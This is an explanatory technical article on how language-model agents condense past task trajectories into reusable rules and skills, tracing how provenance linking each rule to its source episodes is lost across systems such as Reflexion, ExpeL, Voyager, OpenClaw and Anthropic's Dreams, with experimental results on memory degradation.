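# Lost provenance when AI agents compress experience into general rules

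## How agents turn episodes into rules

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a neural network trained on text, to choose actions, which it carries out through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order system. Many agents keep notes between tasks. A model reads the record of a finished task and writes a short general rule, which the agent follows in later tasks, usually without the record it came from. The rule can be wrong, or right only in the circumstances it came from. Checking it requires provenance, the information that links the rule back to the record, and many agents keep little of this information.

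### Trajectories, and why agents condense them

An episode is one attempt at one task, from the request to the outcome. A trajectory is the stored step-by-step record of what the agent observed, what it did, what its tools returned and how the episode ended. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) represents this as an instruction *q* and a sequence of steps, each a pair (*o*, *a*) of an observation and an action. Many trajectories also contain text that the model wrote before each action, because ReAct, a common prompting method, alternates written reasoning with actions.

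*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a short example from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, in which an agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent opens several drawers, then walks to desk 1, where the description lists both a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug, then goes to look for a lamp at desk 2, which has none. It writes that it has found one and tries twice to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

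*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent usually finishes a task, resets and discards what it gathered. To improve, an agent has to keep something from earlier tasks. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between raw experience (trajectories to imitate) and condensed experience (summaries and heuristics distilled from trajectories). Either kind goes into the prompt as text. The model's weights don't change, unlike in experience replay, where developers train a model on stored episodes.

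One early reason to condense an agent's experience was the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) reported that the full history of one simulated character did not fit, and could distract the model anyway. Context windows have since grown a great deal, which weakens this argument, but cost is still a reason to condense. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, points out that without stored procedures an agent has to work out the same procedure again in every task, which adds the cost of generating that text each time.

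Repetition is another reason, since similar episodes yield similar lessons. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists thirteen rules that a model drew from question-answering tasks, and two of them overlap even though the list had already been through a procedure meant to remove duplicates. For comparing entities, the tenth rule recommends tracking an attribute for each entity separately, and the thirteenth recommends keeping a clear record of each entity's attributes.

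Agents also generalize so that lessons transfer to new tasks. A lesson from a trajectory about one mug and one desk must drop those details to help with other objects in other rooms, but it is difficult to drop only those details. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) states that abstraction "must preserve the assumptions under which the episodes support an insight". Such assumptions are applicability conditions, circumstances under which the lesson holds and outside which it may fail.

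Some researchers doubt that condensing experience is worthwhile. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions and can pick out what is relevant. Their own system still stores distilled notes rather than trajectories.

### Four designs from 2023

Current methods come from a handful of papers published within a few months of each other. The methods differ widely in how much of the link between a rule and its source they preserve.

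Reflexion divides the work between three roles, all of which a language model can fill. The Actor attempts the task, the Evaluator scores the trajectory, and after a failure the Self-Reflection model reads both and writes a short passage on what went wrong and what to do next time. The trigger for reflection can be crude. In ALFWorld, one version reflects whenever the agent has repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles, or has taken more than 30 actions. The passage goes into long-term memory, the environment resets, and the agent tries the same task again. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks this way. After the failure with the mug, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug and that it would go to desk 1, where the lamp was, and the second attempt succeeded.

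This design links a reflection to its trajectory by position. The algorithm appends the reflection to the memory for the current task, with no identifier for the attempt that produced it. Shinn and colleagues usually cap that memory at one to three reflections and treat the trajectory as short-term memory only. An identifier would add little here, because a reflection serves only the next few attempts at the same task. The design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) implements it with a memory that holds three reflections and drops the oldest first.

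Generative Agents has an explicit tie. Park and colleagues built a simulated town of 25 characters who have no set tasks to pass or fail, so the raw material is a stream of observations, each with a description and timestamps. A model rates the importance of every new memory from 1 to 10. When the ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day, the character reflects:

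1. The model reads the 100 most recent records and proposes three questions that they could answer.
2. The software retrieves the memories relevant to each question, earlier reflections included.
3. The model infers five insights and cites its grounds for each by number, in the format "insight (because of 1, 5, 3)".
4. The software reads off those numbers and stores each insight with pointers to the memories cited.

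One character, Klaus Mueller, generates the reflection that he is dedicated to his research on gentrification, with pointers to memories 1, 2, 8 and 15. Since reflections can cite other reflections, they form a tree with observations at its leaves, which a person could follow from any general belief down to particular events. Reflections were meant to improve inference, not to support auditing. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, Klaus names the neighbour he passes most often if he has only observations, but with reflections he names Maria, who shares his interest in research. The same model writes both the insight and the list of grounds, and no step tests whether memory 8, for example, supports the conclusion, so the pointers show only what the model cited.

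ExpeL carries lessons from one task to others. The agent first works through a set of training tasks, with Reflexion-style retries after failures, and saves every trajectory in a pool. A second model reads the current list of rules along with either a failed and a successful attempt at the same task or a batch of successes at different tasks. It can add a rule, edit one, vote one up or vote one down. A new rule starts with a count of two. An upvote or an edit adds one, a downvote subtracts one, and the software deletes the rule when its count reaches zero. For each new task, the prompt contains the whole list of rules and the successful trajectories most similar to that task.

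The software keeps both the trajectories and the rules, but not a record of which trajectories each rule came from. The extraction prompt includes the instruction "Do not mention the trials in the rules", because every rule should be generally applicable. The software later puts trajectories back into the prompt, but it picks them for their similarity to the new task, whether or not any rule was based on them.

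The count is a poor substitute for provenance because it doesn't reliably show how many lessons went into a rule. An edit raises the count even though it changes the wording, so a rule with a count of five may have reached it through three edits and no votes of agreement. The prompt also requires a downvote for rules that contradict or duplicate others, so a low count can mean that a rule is false or merely redundant.

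Zhao and colleagues also transferred the rules from HotpotQA, a set of questions to answer from Wikipedia, to FEVER, a set of claims to verify. A model rewrote the rule list as a single paragraph for the new tasks and was instructed not to state which rule each sentence used. The agent using this method succeeded on 70% of FEVER tasks, compared with 63% for a plain ReAct agent. The paragraph was derived from the rules, which were themselves derived from trajectories, but neither link was recorded.

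*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) stores lessons as programs. GPT-4 plays the video game Minecraft by writing JavaScript functions. The model proposes a task and writes code for it, the game returns messages and errors, and the model revises the code for up to four rounds. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the character has done the task. If it has, the software saves the function in a library as a skill. GPT-3.5 writes a description of the skill, and the software indexes the skill by the description's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each later task, the software retrieves the five closest skills, and new skills can call old ones.

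The published pseudocode adds only a skill's code to the library. It records the completed task in a separate list and doesn't save the discarded drafts, error messages or critiques in either place. The code incidentally preserves some of the skill's history. A function name like mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0 identifies the task, and calls between functions show which skills build on others. But the code doesn't show why the skill was accepted, and the evidence can be weak. One worked example in the judge's prompt counts a zombie as killed because the character has rotten flesh, although the judge is given only the final inventory and the character could have had the flesh before the task began. The library doesn't distinguish a skill accepted on such evidence from one accepted on better evidence. Unlike prose, code can be rerun to test whether the skill works now, but that doesn't show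 why the agent trusted it.

### The pipeline in current systems

Later systems differ in their components but mostly follow the same sequence: extract, consolidate, store, retrieve, act. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar process, in which execution traces become skills through selection, abstraction, organisation and packaging.

Extraction turns trajectories into lessons. Agent Workflow Memory does this for agents that browse the web. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. A model then picks out routines, called workflows, that are likely to recur in the trajectories judged successful. For example, it might take the smaller routine of searching for a product from an order for dry cat food on Amazon, and the prompt asks it to replace "dry cat food" with the placeholder "{product-name}". With these workflows in its prompt, the agent completed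 35.5% of the 812 web tasks in the WebArena benchmark, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without hand-written workflows. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes the method for having no way to learn from failures. Newer systems such as ReasoningBank and EvolveR draw on failures as well.

Consolidation merges, rewrites or drops lessons to leave a smaller set of rules. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the usual ways of doing it "fragile and hard to validate", and Zhang and colleagues recorded one failure. They tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system in which a model rewrites its entire memory at each step, on a benchmark of everyday app tasks. At step 60, the memory held 18,282 tokens (word fragments) and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the memory had shrunk to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 57.1%,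 below the 63.7% the agent scored without any memory.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) avoids rewriting its whole collection of rules. It uses three model roles: the Generator attempts tasks, the Reflector draws lessons from the trajectories, and the Curator turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the existing collection without using a model, and a de-duplication step compares embeddings and prunes entries that are too similar. This preserves the wording of rules well, but pruning a duplicate can discard the evidence that a second episode led to the same lesson. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a system that instead adds a repeated fact's support and provenance to the existing entry, without changing the entry's text.

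The results go into a rule store, the files or database where the agent keeps its rules and skills. Each ACE entry has its content, a unique identifier and two counters for how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. This is more bookkeeping than most designs have, and it makes each rule easy to find and change. But the fields that Zhang and colleagues list do not include the episode a rule came from.

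The software selects rules for the current task and adds them to the prompt. Agent Workflow Memory keeps a small collection of rules for each website and loads all of it. EvolveR, the system in *From Interactions to Principles*, scores each principle by its past usefulness and retrieves the highest-ranked ones.

Then the agent acts, and its actions produce the next trajectory. This loop complicates any later search for evidence. In one run of Agent Workflow Memory, the agent learned a workflow for finding a place on a map by its name. It then followed that workflow in a task that asked for a zip code, and from that success it learned a second, longer workflow for finding the zip code of a place. The origin set of a rule or skill is the list of episodes it derives from, directly or indirectly, so the origin set of the zip-code workflow includes the episodes behind the place-name workflow.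 A stored workflow has a description and a series of steps, but no field for this list. The zip-code episode is also not independent evidence that the first workflow is sound, because the agent was following that workflow at the time.

### What provenance has to answer

*PROV DM*, a data model published in 2013 by the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), contains the standard definition of provenance. It defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing or influencing a thing, which can be used to judge the thing's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. In a rule store, provenance is the record of which sources an item was made from, by what process, and on whose authority. Knowing one of these does not establish the other two.

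*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* gives the example of a customer-support agent that handles hundreds of returns and consolidates them into the rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement.

- **Which episodes?** The origin set would show whether the rule rests on hundreds of returns or on three, and whether they all concerned one product in one week.
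- **What transformation?** The seven-day limit may have been in the episodes, or a model may have introduced it while merging two lessons. To tell, one needs to know which model rewrote what, under which prompt.
- **Whose authority?** The limit might come from the shop's written policy, from a supervisor, or from customers whose claims the agent accepted.

Even a complete origin set would not show whether anyone had authorized the agent's actions. A hundred genuine episodes in which the agent sent express replacements prove that it sent them, but not that anyone had allowed it to. Ding and colleagues treat authority as separate from provenance. They define provenance as source, timestamp and transformation, and authority as whatever permits a stored item to influence an action. The W3C model, by contrast, includes the parties responsible for a thing in its provenance. Under either definition,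 someone has to record the authorization, but none of the six designs described here has a field for authority, and only Generative Agents records sources. This fits a wider pattern that Ding and colleagues found when they coded 435 works on persistent agents, in which researchers have put more effort into accumulating and retrieving stored state than into governing or repairing it.

### Readable rules and checkable rules

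Several of the original papers present plain language as a safeguard. Zhao and colleagues call ExpeL inherently interpretable because users can inspect its rules and remove harmful ones, and Shinn and colleagues suggest that written reflections could make agents easier to diagnose. People can indeed read a written rule and delete it, which they can't do with a number inside a neural network. But a clear rule can still misrepresent the evidence it came from.

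In the mug and lamp example, the reflection blames the order of the search and says the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug. In the second attempt the agent again picked up the mug first, and succeeded because the lamp stood on the same desk. Its real mistake in the first attempt was to leave a desk with a lamp for a desk without one. The reflection was right about where the lamp was, which is why the second attempt succeeded. Its advice about search order sounds like a general lesson but is wrong, and a system would keep that advice if it distilled the reflection into a rule for other rooms. A reader can discover the error only because the paper prints the trajectory beside the reflection. Such errors may be common enough to matter. When Zhao and colleagues added reflections to the material from which ExpeL draws its rules, success on HotpotQA fell from 39% to 29%, and they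 suspected that some reflections contained invented claims.

A rule can accurately reflect its episodes and still mislead if it leaves out when it applies. One of the ExpeL rules from HotpotQA advises that, after several failed searches, the answer may be in the observations already made. Agents with this rule offered their best guess in cases where earlier agents had answered "Unknown". That is sound advice on HotpotQA, where an answer scores only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a wrong guess scores no worse than "Unknown". The rule does not mention this scoring, and it was carried over into the paragraph for FEVER, where "not enough info" is one of the three permitted answers and sometimes the correct one. The paragraph does add that the information may be insufficient, and overall success on FEVER went up, though the published figures do not isolate the effect of that one sentence.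 In an agent that answers questions about medicines or refunds, the same rule would encourage a guess where "I don't know" is the better reply. Someone reading the rule would need the episodes and the benchmark's scoring method to see this risk.

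## Where the link to the evidence is lost

A rule loses its link to the trajectory behind it over several steps. Extraction drops context, merging drops the identity of the sources, rewriting drops searchable wording, and promotion to a skill moves the result into a separate store.

### Extraction

Some context is already missing before a model writes any lesson. According to Ding and colleagues, the typical agent log stores surface text without its source, timestamp or trust level. In such a log, a delivery address looks the same whether the customer typed it or the agent read it in an email.

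Extraction then adds guesswork, because the model usually gets a trajectory of many actions with a single label, success or failure, which doesn't show which action caused the outcome. As Lee, Choi and colleagues explain in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), any extraction method has to guess which actions mattered and under which conditions. The model then writes the guess down as an instruction, without marking it as a guess. In one of their examples, from ALFWorld, the household simulation with the mug and lamp, a lamp task is over once the object is beside the lit lamp, according to an ExpeL rule. The run that produced the rule contradicts it, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

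To estimate how often this happens, Lee and colleagues also collected 355 failures across five memory systems, including their own, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They had a language model look for the cause of each failure, and it traced 184 (52%) to a memory item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, and in 41 it was valid but the agent applied it outside its scope. These are the two faults that checking the original run can reveal. The split is rough because it rests on one model's judgment and agents vary from run to run.

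Developers often remove context on purpose. In the IBM design described in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, a model makes descriptions of subtasks as abstract as possible before the software groups them. It replaces names with placeholders, maps "get", "fetch" and "obtain" to one verb, and removes the purpose of the action. "Retrieve credentials in order to check subscription status" becomes "Retrieve service account credentials", the rationale being that the purpose doesn't affect how an agent retrieves credentials. That is probably true, but the purpose may well affect whether the agent should have them.

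The same design requires every lesson to be traceable and stores the identifiers of its source trajectories, so a person could still look up the missing purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* recommends keeping the supporting cases so that a reader can inspect a lesson's assumptions when a new task differs from the original setting. If a system stores neither the cases nor the identifiers, whatever the model leaves out when it extracts a lesson cannot be recovered.

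### Merging

A rule that merges lessons from several trajectories has several sources. Software loses some or all of them if it copies only one lesson's source to the new rule, or copies none. If it keeps only a count of the merged lessons, a reader can't tell which ones to look up. Merging can also erase who made a claim. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this loss in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory-writing method.

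The model may also merge lessons that don't belong together. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the developers of ACE) tested this with a stream of puzzles of six known types. When the model had to consolidate after every batch, it routinely combined puzzles of different types. When consolidation was optional, it built a clean collection covering all six types, but that took 71 steps and 568 examples. In ALFWorld, moving an object and cleaning it before moving it are similar tasks, and lessons from one misled agents on the other. The merged text no longer included the conditions under which it applied, so it seemed relevant to both. An origin set would expose such a mixture, since the reader would see two kinds of task in the list.

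### Rewriting

Even without a recorded link, a person can sometimes find a rule's source by searching the transcripts for a distinctive phrase. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation* gives two tips that its software would merge. One recommends calling `show_account_passwords()` before login, and the other recommends using "the supervisor password API" before authentication. A search for the function's name would find every trajectory in which the agent called it. If the merged tip keeps only the second wording, an investigator can run that search only if they already know the function's name.

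Zhang and colleagues measured what rewriting does to the usefulness of lessons. They gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles with correct solutions, in the same order, and varied only what it could see and do when it updated its lessons. These were the results after 400 steps:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
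| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw trajectories and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging component, but the evidence for this is less clear than they suggest. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by 20.8 points when the model could still delete lessons, but by only 6.8 when it could only add them. The last two rows are easier to interpret. Even when the model never edited a lesson or saw an earlier one, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with the raw trajectories, so some information is lost the first time a model condenses an episode.

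In the table, hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, although the model couldn't edit them in either case. So the visible lessons were influencing the new ones. A system that records only merges would miss that influence and list too few sources for a new lesson.

### Promotion to a skill

Some agents keep procedures apart from other memories. One is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* describes learned skills as "procedures, not memory". These skills have their own directory, and a separate plugin manages them.

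OpenClaw's *Self-learning* explains how a conversation becomes a skill. Once a session has reached ten model iterations, the software queues a background review, in which a model rereads the conversation and makes at most one change to the skills. The skill leaves out details that are true of only one request, such as a product, date or booking, which remain only in the conversation. If the procedure worked only because of one of those details, the skill won't show it.

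In OpenClaw, the chat displays a row that links to each skill the review changed, so a user who opens the conversation can find the skill. Getting from the skill back to the conversation is harder. The change feed records who changed which skill, when and why, but the documentation mentions no field for the conversation that supplied the lesson. The feed keeps the newest 500 entries per agent, and the software keeps the newest ten saved versions of each skill, so eleven later changes are enough to remove the original text. Merged skills are easier to trace than in most systems, because when a review folds one skill into another, it archives the absorbed skill with a pointer to the one that absorbed it.

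A separate store also needs separate maintenance. OpenClaw has a command that purges memories from a given session, but according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the command doesn't reach other plugins' stores. A skill from the same session would therefore stay in use.

### Three kinds of loss

These steps can leave an investigator in quite different positions, depending on what survives.

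The evidence may be deleted. Zhang and colleagues test a design in which the model must consolidate in every round and no episode stays in the agent's memory afterwards. Unless someone has kept a copy elsewhere, nobody can recover the reason for a rule. Testing the rule on new tasks may still show that it fails, but not whether it fails because the model misread an episode or because circumstances have changed since.

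The trajectories behind a rule may still be on disk, with no record connecting them to it. An investigator can search for similar episodes and may find the right one, but can't distinguish a source from an episode that resembles it, or know when the search is complete. Such a search can be enough to understand one suspicious rule, but not to promise someone that every rule based on their data is gone.

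A rule's record may also list many more episodes than the rule came from. If the list is complete, it still rules out every episode that isn't on it. But to find the actual source, someone has to read the whole list, and to remove a bad episode's influence without reading the list, they have to discard every rule that shares it.

WikiTrace, the system that Lee and colleagues built, avoids all three. It processes each run separately and writes at most three lessons from it. Each lesson links to a summary of why the run succeeded or failed, and to the trajectory, which the system stores unchanged. WikiTrace never merges, edits or deletes a lesson, so each one has exactly one source run. Tracing a lesson to its source is harder in products that consolidate lessons. The drawback of WikiTrace's approach is that lessons may repeat or contradict each other, and the agent has to sort them out while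 it works.

### IBM's altk-evolve

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes altk-evolve, an open-source library that IBM also uses in its CUGA agent and its watsonx Orchestrate platform. A model writes one to three lessons per trajectory. The software groups similar lessons, and a model merges two of them only if following one amounts to following the other. Each resulting rule has a support count, the number of lessons merged into it. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 147 trajectories yielded 290 lessons, which became 191 rules. 144 of these rules came from a single lesson each, and the other 47 combined the remaining 146 lessons.

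When the team turned its research code into a product, it found two faults in the bookkeeping. An earlier version of the consolidation step built each merged rule's metadata from a fixed list of fields and dropped all others without raising an error. It lost the support count and a generation-method tag that another team relied on. This fault is easy to introduce in any pipeline of this type, because a developer who adds a field at extraction must also remember to add it to a list elsewhere in the code, or the merge will drop it.

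The other fault made counts too high. The model identified the lessons in a merge by index and sometimes repeated an index. If it returned 4, 7 and 7, the first version of the code counted three lessons instead of two. An error of one can matter because the library's retrieval mode puts every rule with a support of three or more into every prompt. An automated code reviewer found this fault before any person did.

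The software now requires the support counts of all the rules to add up to the number of original lessons. It reports the total before and after consolidation, and it carries over word for word any lesson that the model left out. This check would expose both faults, but not a lesson that the model had merged into the wrong rule, because the total would be the same.

The faults in altk-evolve left the evidence stored but not linked to the rules. Jayaram and colleagues kept every trajectory, including failures, and the library stores the lessons, so a developer could run the consolidation again, though the model might merge the lessons differently. Restoring the count repaired the ranking of rules but did not create an origin set, so a support of five doesn't identify the five lessons. It also doesn't prove that there were five episodes, because one episode can yield up to three lessons and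 the published procedure doesn't prohibit merging them. The metadata that Jayaram and colleagues list also include a source task, which would narrow a search to attempts at that task.

### OpenClaw before August 2026

OpenClaw's developers ran into the problem when they considered how to delete memories. Their *Memory provenance plan* (2026), accepted on 25 August, starts from two guarantees that companies needed and the built-in memory could not provide. Companies needed to keep certain sources, such as email, out of long-term memory. They also needed to delete every memory derived from a particular session, person or type of source, for instance when an employee leaves or someone requests erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

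The software had the session's identifier whenever it wrote a memory, but it never stored the identifier as a separate field that a database could look up. The identifier was only embedded in file paths, in a prefix on each line of the collected session text, and in the headings of daily notes. As long as a line was unchanged, a program could read its prefix and find the session.

OpenClaw's consolidation step, which it calls dreaming, merges entries from different sessions into new text and loses the prefixes that linked them to those sessions. After one such run, according to the plan, "no deterministic join from memory text back to source sessions exists". A join matches database records by a shared value, which here would be the session identifier. Without one, you can only guess where a memory came from by comparing its wording with the transcripts. Keeping a single prefix wouldn't have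 been enough, because a memory can draw on several sessions, each of which can also contribute to other memories.

This is a case of unlinked evidence. The transcripts remained in a session store that the memory system does not manage, but one run of a routine process disconnected them from the memories. OpenClaw now records the source sessions of automatically ingested entries. It can't add them to material that older versions had already staged, so some older memories may stay unlinked permanently.

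The new records are less precise for memory files that an agent edits directly. They link a file to a session but don't identify which lines the session contributed, so in a long file they don't show where any one rule came from.

### Anthropic's Dreams

Dreams is a consolidation feature of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced it in May as a research preview. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a dream takes one existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions. A model of the customer's choice merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights. The dream writes the result to a separate output store and never changes its inputs.

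Much of this is good practice. The record of each dream lists the input store, the sessions, the output store, the model, any customer instructions, and the start and end times. The process runs as its own session, and Anthropic archives the transcript when it finishes. For a whole store, then, a customer can establish what went in and which model transformed it under which instructions. Customers can also inspect the output before using it, and discard it if they don't like it.

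A single entry is harder to trace when a dream wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, developers can use an audit log to tell which agent and session a memory came from. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* shows that the log records each change to a memory as a version, which identifies the user, API key, service account or session that made the change. When an agent writes down a lesson in the middle of a task, the session that wrote it is also the session it came from, so the log identifies the source. When a dream writes the entry, the log would presumably identify the dream's own session, not the customer conversation from which the model took the lesson. None of the documented fields lists the source sessions of an individual entry. Jayaram and colleagues also noticed that the documentation gives no sign that Dreams preserves how many times a lesson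 occurred.

Dreams links its evidence too broadly to show where an entry came from. An entry that first appears in the output could come from any of up to 100 sessions, from the input store, or from a combination of these. The number of possible sources grows if a customer uses one dream's output as the next one's input. After three dreams of 100 different sessions each, an entry has up to 300 possible source sessions, not counting those in which agents wrote to the stores directly.

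A customer can narrow this down with some work. The dream leaves the input store unchanged, so the customer can compare it with the output store to see which entries are new or reworded. The archived transcript shows what the model read and wrote, and in what order. That may point to a likely source, but if the model read forty sessions before writing an entry, it could have drawn on any of them.

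Routine cleanup can also delete the evidence that this broad link points to. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* suggests that customers whose store is filling up run a dream, switch to the output store, and then archive or delete the original. Archiving preserves the evidence, because it only makes the store read-only. Deleting the store removes all its memories and their versions, including the record of which session wrote which entries. The session transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. Even in a store that the customer keeps, Anthropic may delete past versions after 30 days, although it always keeps the recent versions of a live memory.

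## How much of the raw record to keep

The team that runs an agent can keep only the rules a model writes from the agent's trajectories, only the trajectories, or both. Rules are shorter and transfer more easily to new tasks, while trajectories preserve details that seemed unimportant when the model wrote the rules. Keeping both takes more storage and requires linking the rules to the trajectories.

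A team can put only rules in its agent's prompt and still keep every trajectory in an archive that auditors can read. Most experiments measure what helps an agent with its next task, so they give direct evidence about what to put in the prompt but only indirect evidence about what to archive.

### A testbed with known answers

Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream for the puzzle tests of merging and rewriting described above. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. The stream has six types of puzzle, called families, including one about objects inside a frame and one that requires the solver to group objects by shape.

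In the main experiments, the software supplies a correct solution with every puzzle, so a bad lesson can't come from a failed attempt that the agent mistook for a success. Each puzzle's family is also known, so the experimenters can see when a model mixes two families in one lesson. The agent has a buffer for episodes (puzzles with their solutions) and a separate store for lessons. At each step, the model can retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate episodes into a lesson. The test is 50 new puzzles from the same families.

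### One pass or a stream of updates

Zhang and colleagues compared two schedules for writing lessons from the same trajectories. In one-pass consolidation, the model reads all the trajectories at once. In streaming consolidation, it updates its lessons after each batch, as an agent in daily use would have to. In ALFWorld, success was 17 to 38 points lower with streaming than with one-pass consolidation. A separate pass for each type of task gave the best results.

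The best-known result from Zhang and colleagues concerns 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model consolidated lessons from correct solutions to those puzzles, then tried the puzzles again. After ten rounds of streaming it solved only 10 of the 19, whereas with one-pass consolidation it still solved at least 18. The paper's abstract and project page both misstate this result, saying that the model "fails on 54%" of the puzzles. But 54% is roughly its accuracy, so it failed on about 46%.

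The contrast was smaller over ten repetitions. Average accuracy was 55.8% with streaming and 70.0% with one-pass consolidation, so either a single pass also lowered accuracy or GPT-5.4 solves these puzzles less reliably than the first run suggested. The second explanation is probably partly right. The experimenters chose the 19 puzzles because the model had solved them, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail on the next try even without memory.

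A larger test helps separate the two effects. It uses the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of its ten runs without memory. An epoch is one pass through the stream.

| GPT-5.4, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one epoch | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten epochs | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The way the experimenters picked the puzzles guarantees the 33 out of 33 in the first row, so the fairest comparison is between the other two rows. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points from the first epoch to the tenth, more than three times the standard deviation between runs. This is good evidence that repeated consolidation does harm. The drop of 3.4 points in the first epoch is within the noise.

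After one epoch, average accuracy was almost the same as without memory, but the right-hand column shows that the model never solved 11 of the puzzles in ten attempts. It solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons had apparently made it succeed more consistently on the puzzles they fitted and fail more consistently on the rest. A team that tracked only its agent's average success rate would not notice that the agent had stopped solving some tasks.

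### Forced, optional and no consolidation

Zhang and colleagues also varied how much choice the model had. In the Force condition, it had to consolidate in every round and kept no episodes. In the Auto condition, it could keep episodes, write lessons or do both. In the episode-only condition, it could keep or delete episodes but not write lessons.

In the Auto condition, the model quickly filled its episode buffer and wrote few lessons. To find out which store was useful, the experimenters let it read only one store at a time at four points in the run. It never did better with lessons alone than with no memory, but it kept nearly all of the improvement with episodes alone. The episode-only condition matched or beat Auto, so the lessons contributed very little on these puzzles.

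According to the abstract, agents that preserved episodes were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. The ten-run averages for the two update modes show no such gap. When the model updated its memory after every puzzle, Auto, which let the model choose, finished the stream ahead of Force, 49.0% to 43.2%. Force finished ahead with batches of 8 puzzles (47.8% to 39.8%) and batches of 32 (59.0% to 55.4%). Batch size affected accuracy at least as much as the freedom to choose did.

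The advantage of raw episodes is much clearer. Over ten runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory, 70.4% with raw episodes that recorded solutions in plain language, and 76.6% with raw episodes that recorded them in code. Neither kind of episode became less useful as the stream went on. The setting favours episodes, though, because every stored solution is correct and every test puzzle belongs to a family the agent has already seen, so a stored episode is close to a worked answer.

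Results from more realistic tasks are less uniform. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with all the trajectories in its prompt, 75% with ACE's distilled notes and 69% with Agent Workflow Memory. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% without memory, 66% with all the trajectories and 74% with ACE, so distilled notes can beat raw trajectories. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that anyone proposing a distillation method should test it against the trajectories it distills, which seems right.

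### Decline in stronger models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a better model could manage its own notes well enough to avoid the problem. They ran four leading models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, at their highest reasoning settings, and let the models inspect, revise and delete anything in memory.

| Model | No memory | Best score during the run | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
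| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined, with peaks between step 32 and step 128. The size of the decline is uncertain. Each score comes from 50 puzzles, so one puzzle is worth two points, and GPT-5.5's peak was only one puzzle above its score without memory. The best of several noisy scores will also usually be higher than the last one. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this bias. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above where it started, and the other three models finished at or below their scores without memory.

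A team that tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's memory at step 128 would have found a 12-point improvement and might have approved it. By step 400, the same process had produced a memory that made the model perform 10 points worse than it did with no memory.

Zhang and colleagues used GEPA, an automatic prompt-search method, to improve the instructions for a model whose stored memory had already deteriorated. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the model to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule" and to work from the puzzle's own examples first.

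### Why the lessons went bad

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes, one of which is grouping episodes that don't belong together. One of the model's lessons, drawn from puzzles about objects inside a frame, was to find an object of the same shape outside the frame and copy its colour to the centre of the inner one. Each step resembles something in one of the six families, but no family requires the whole procedure.

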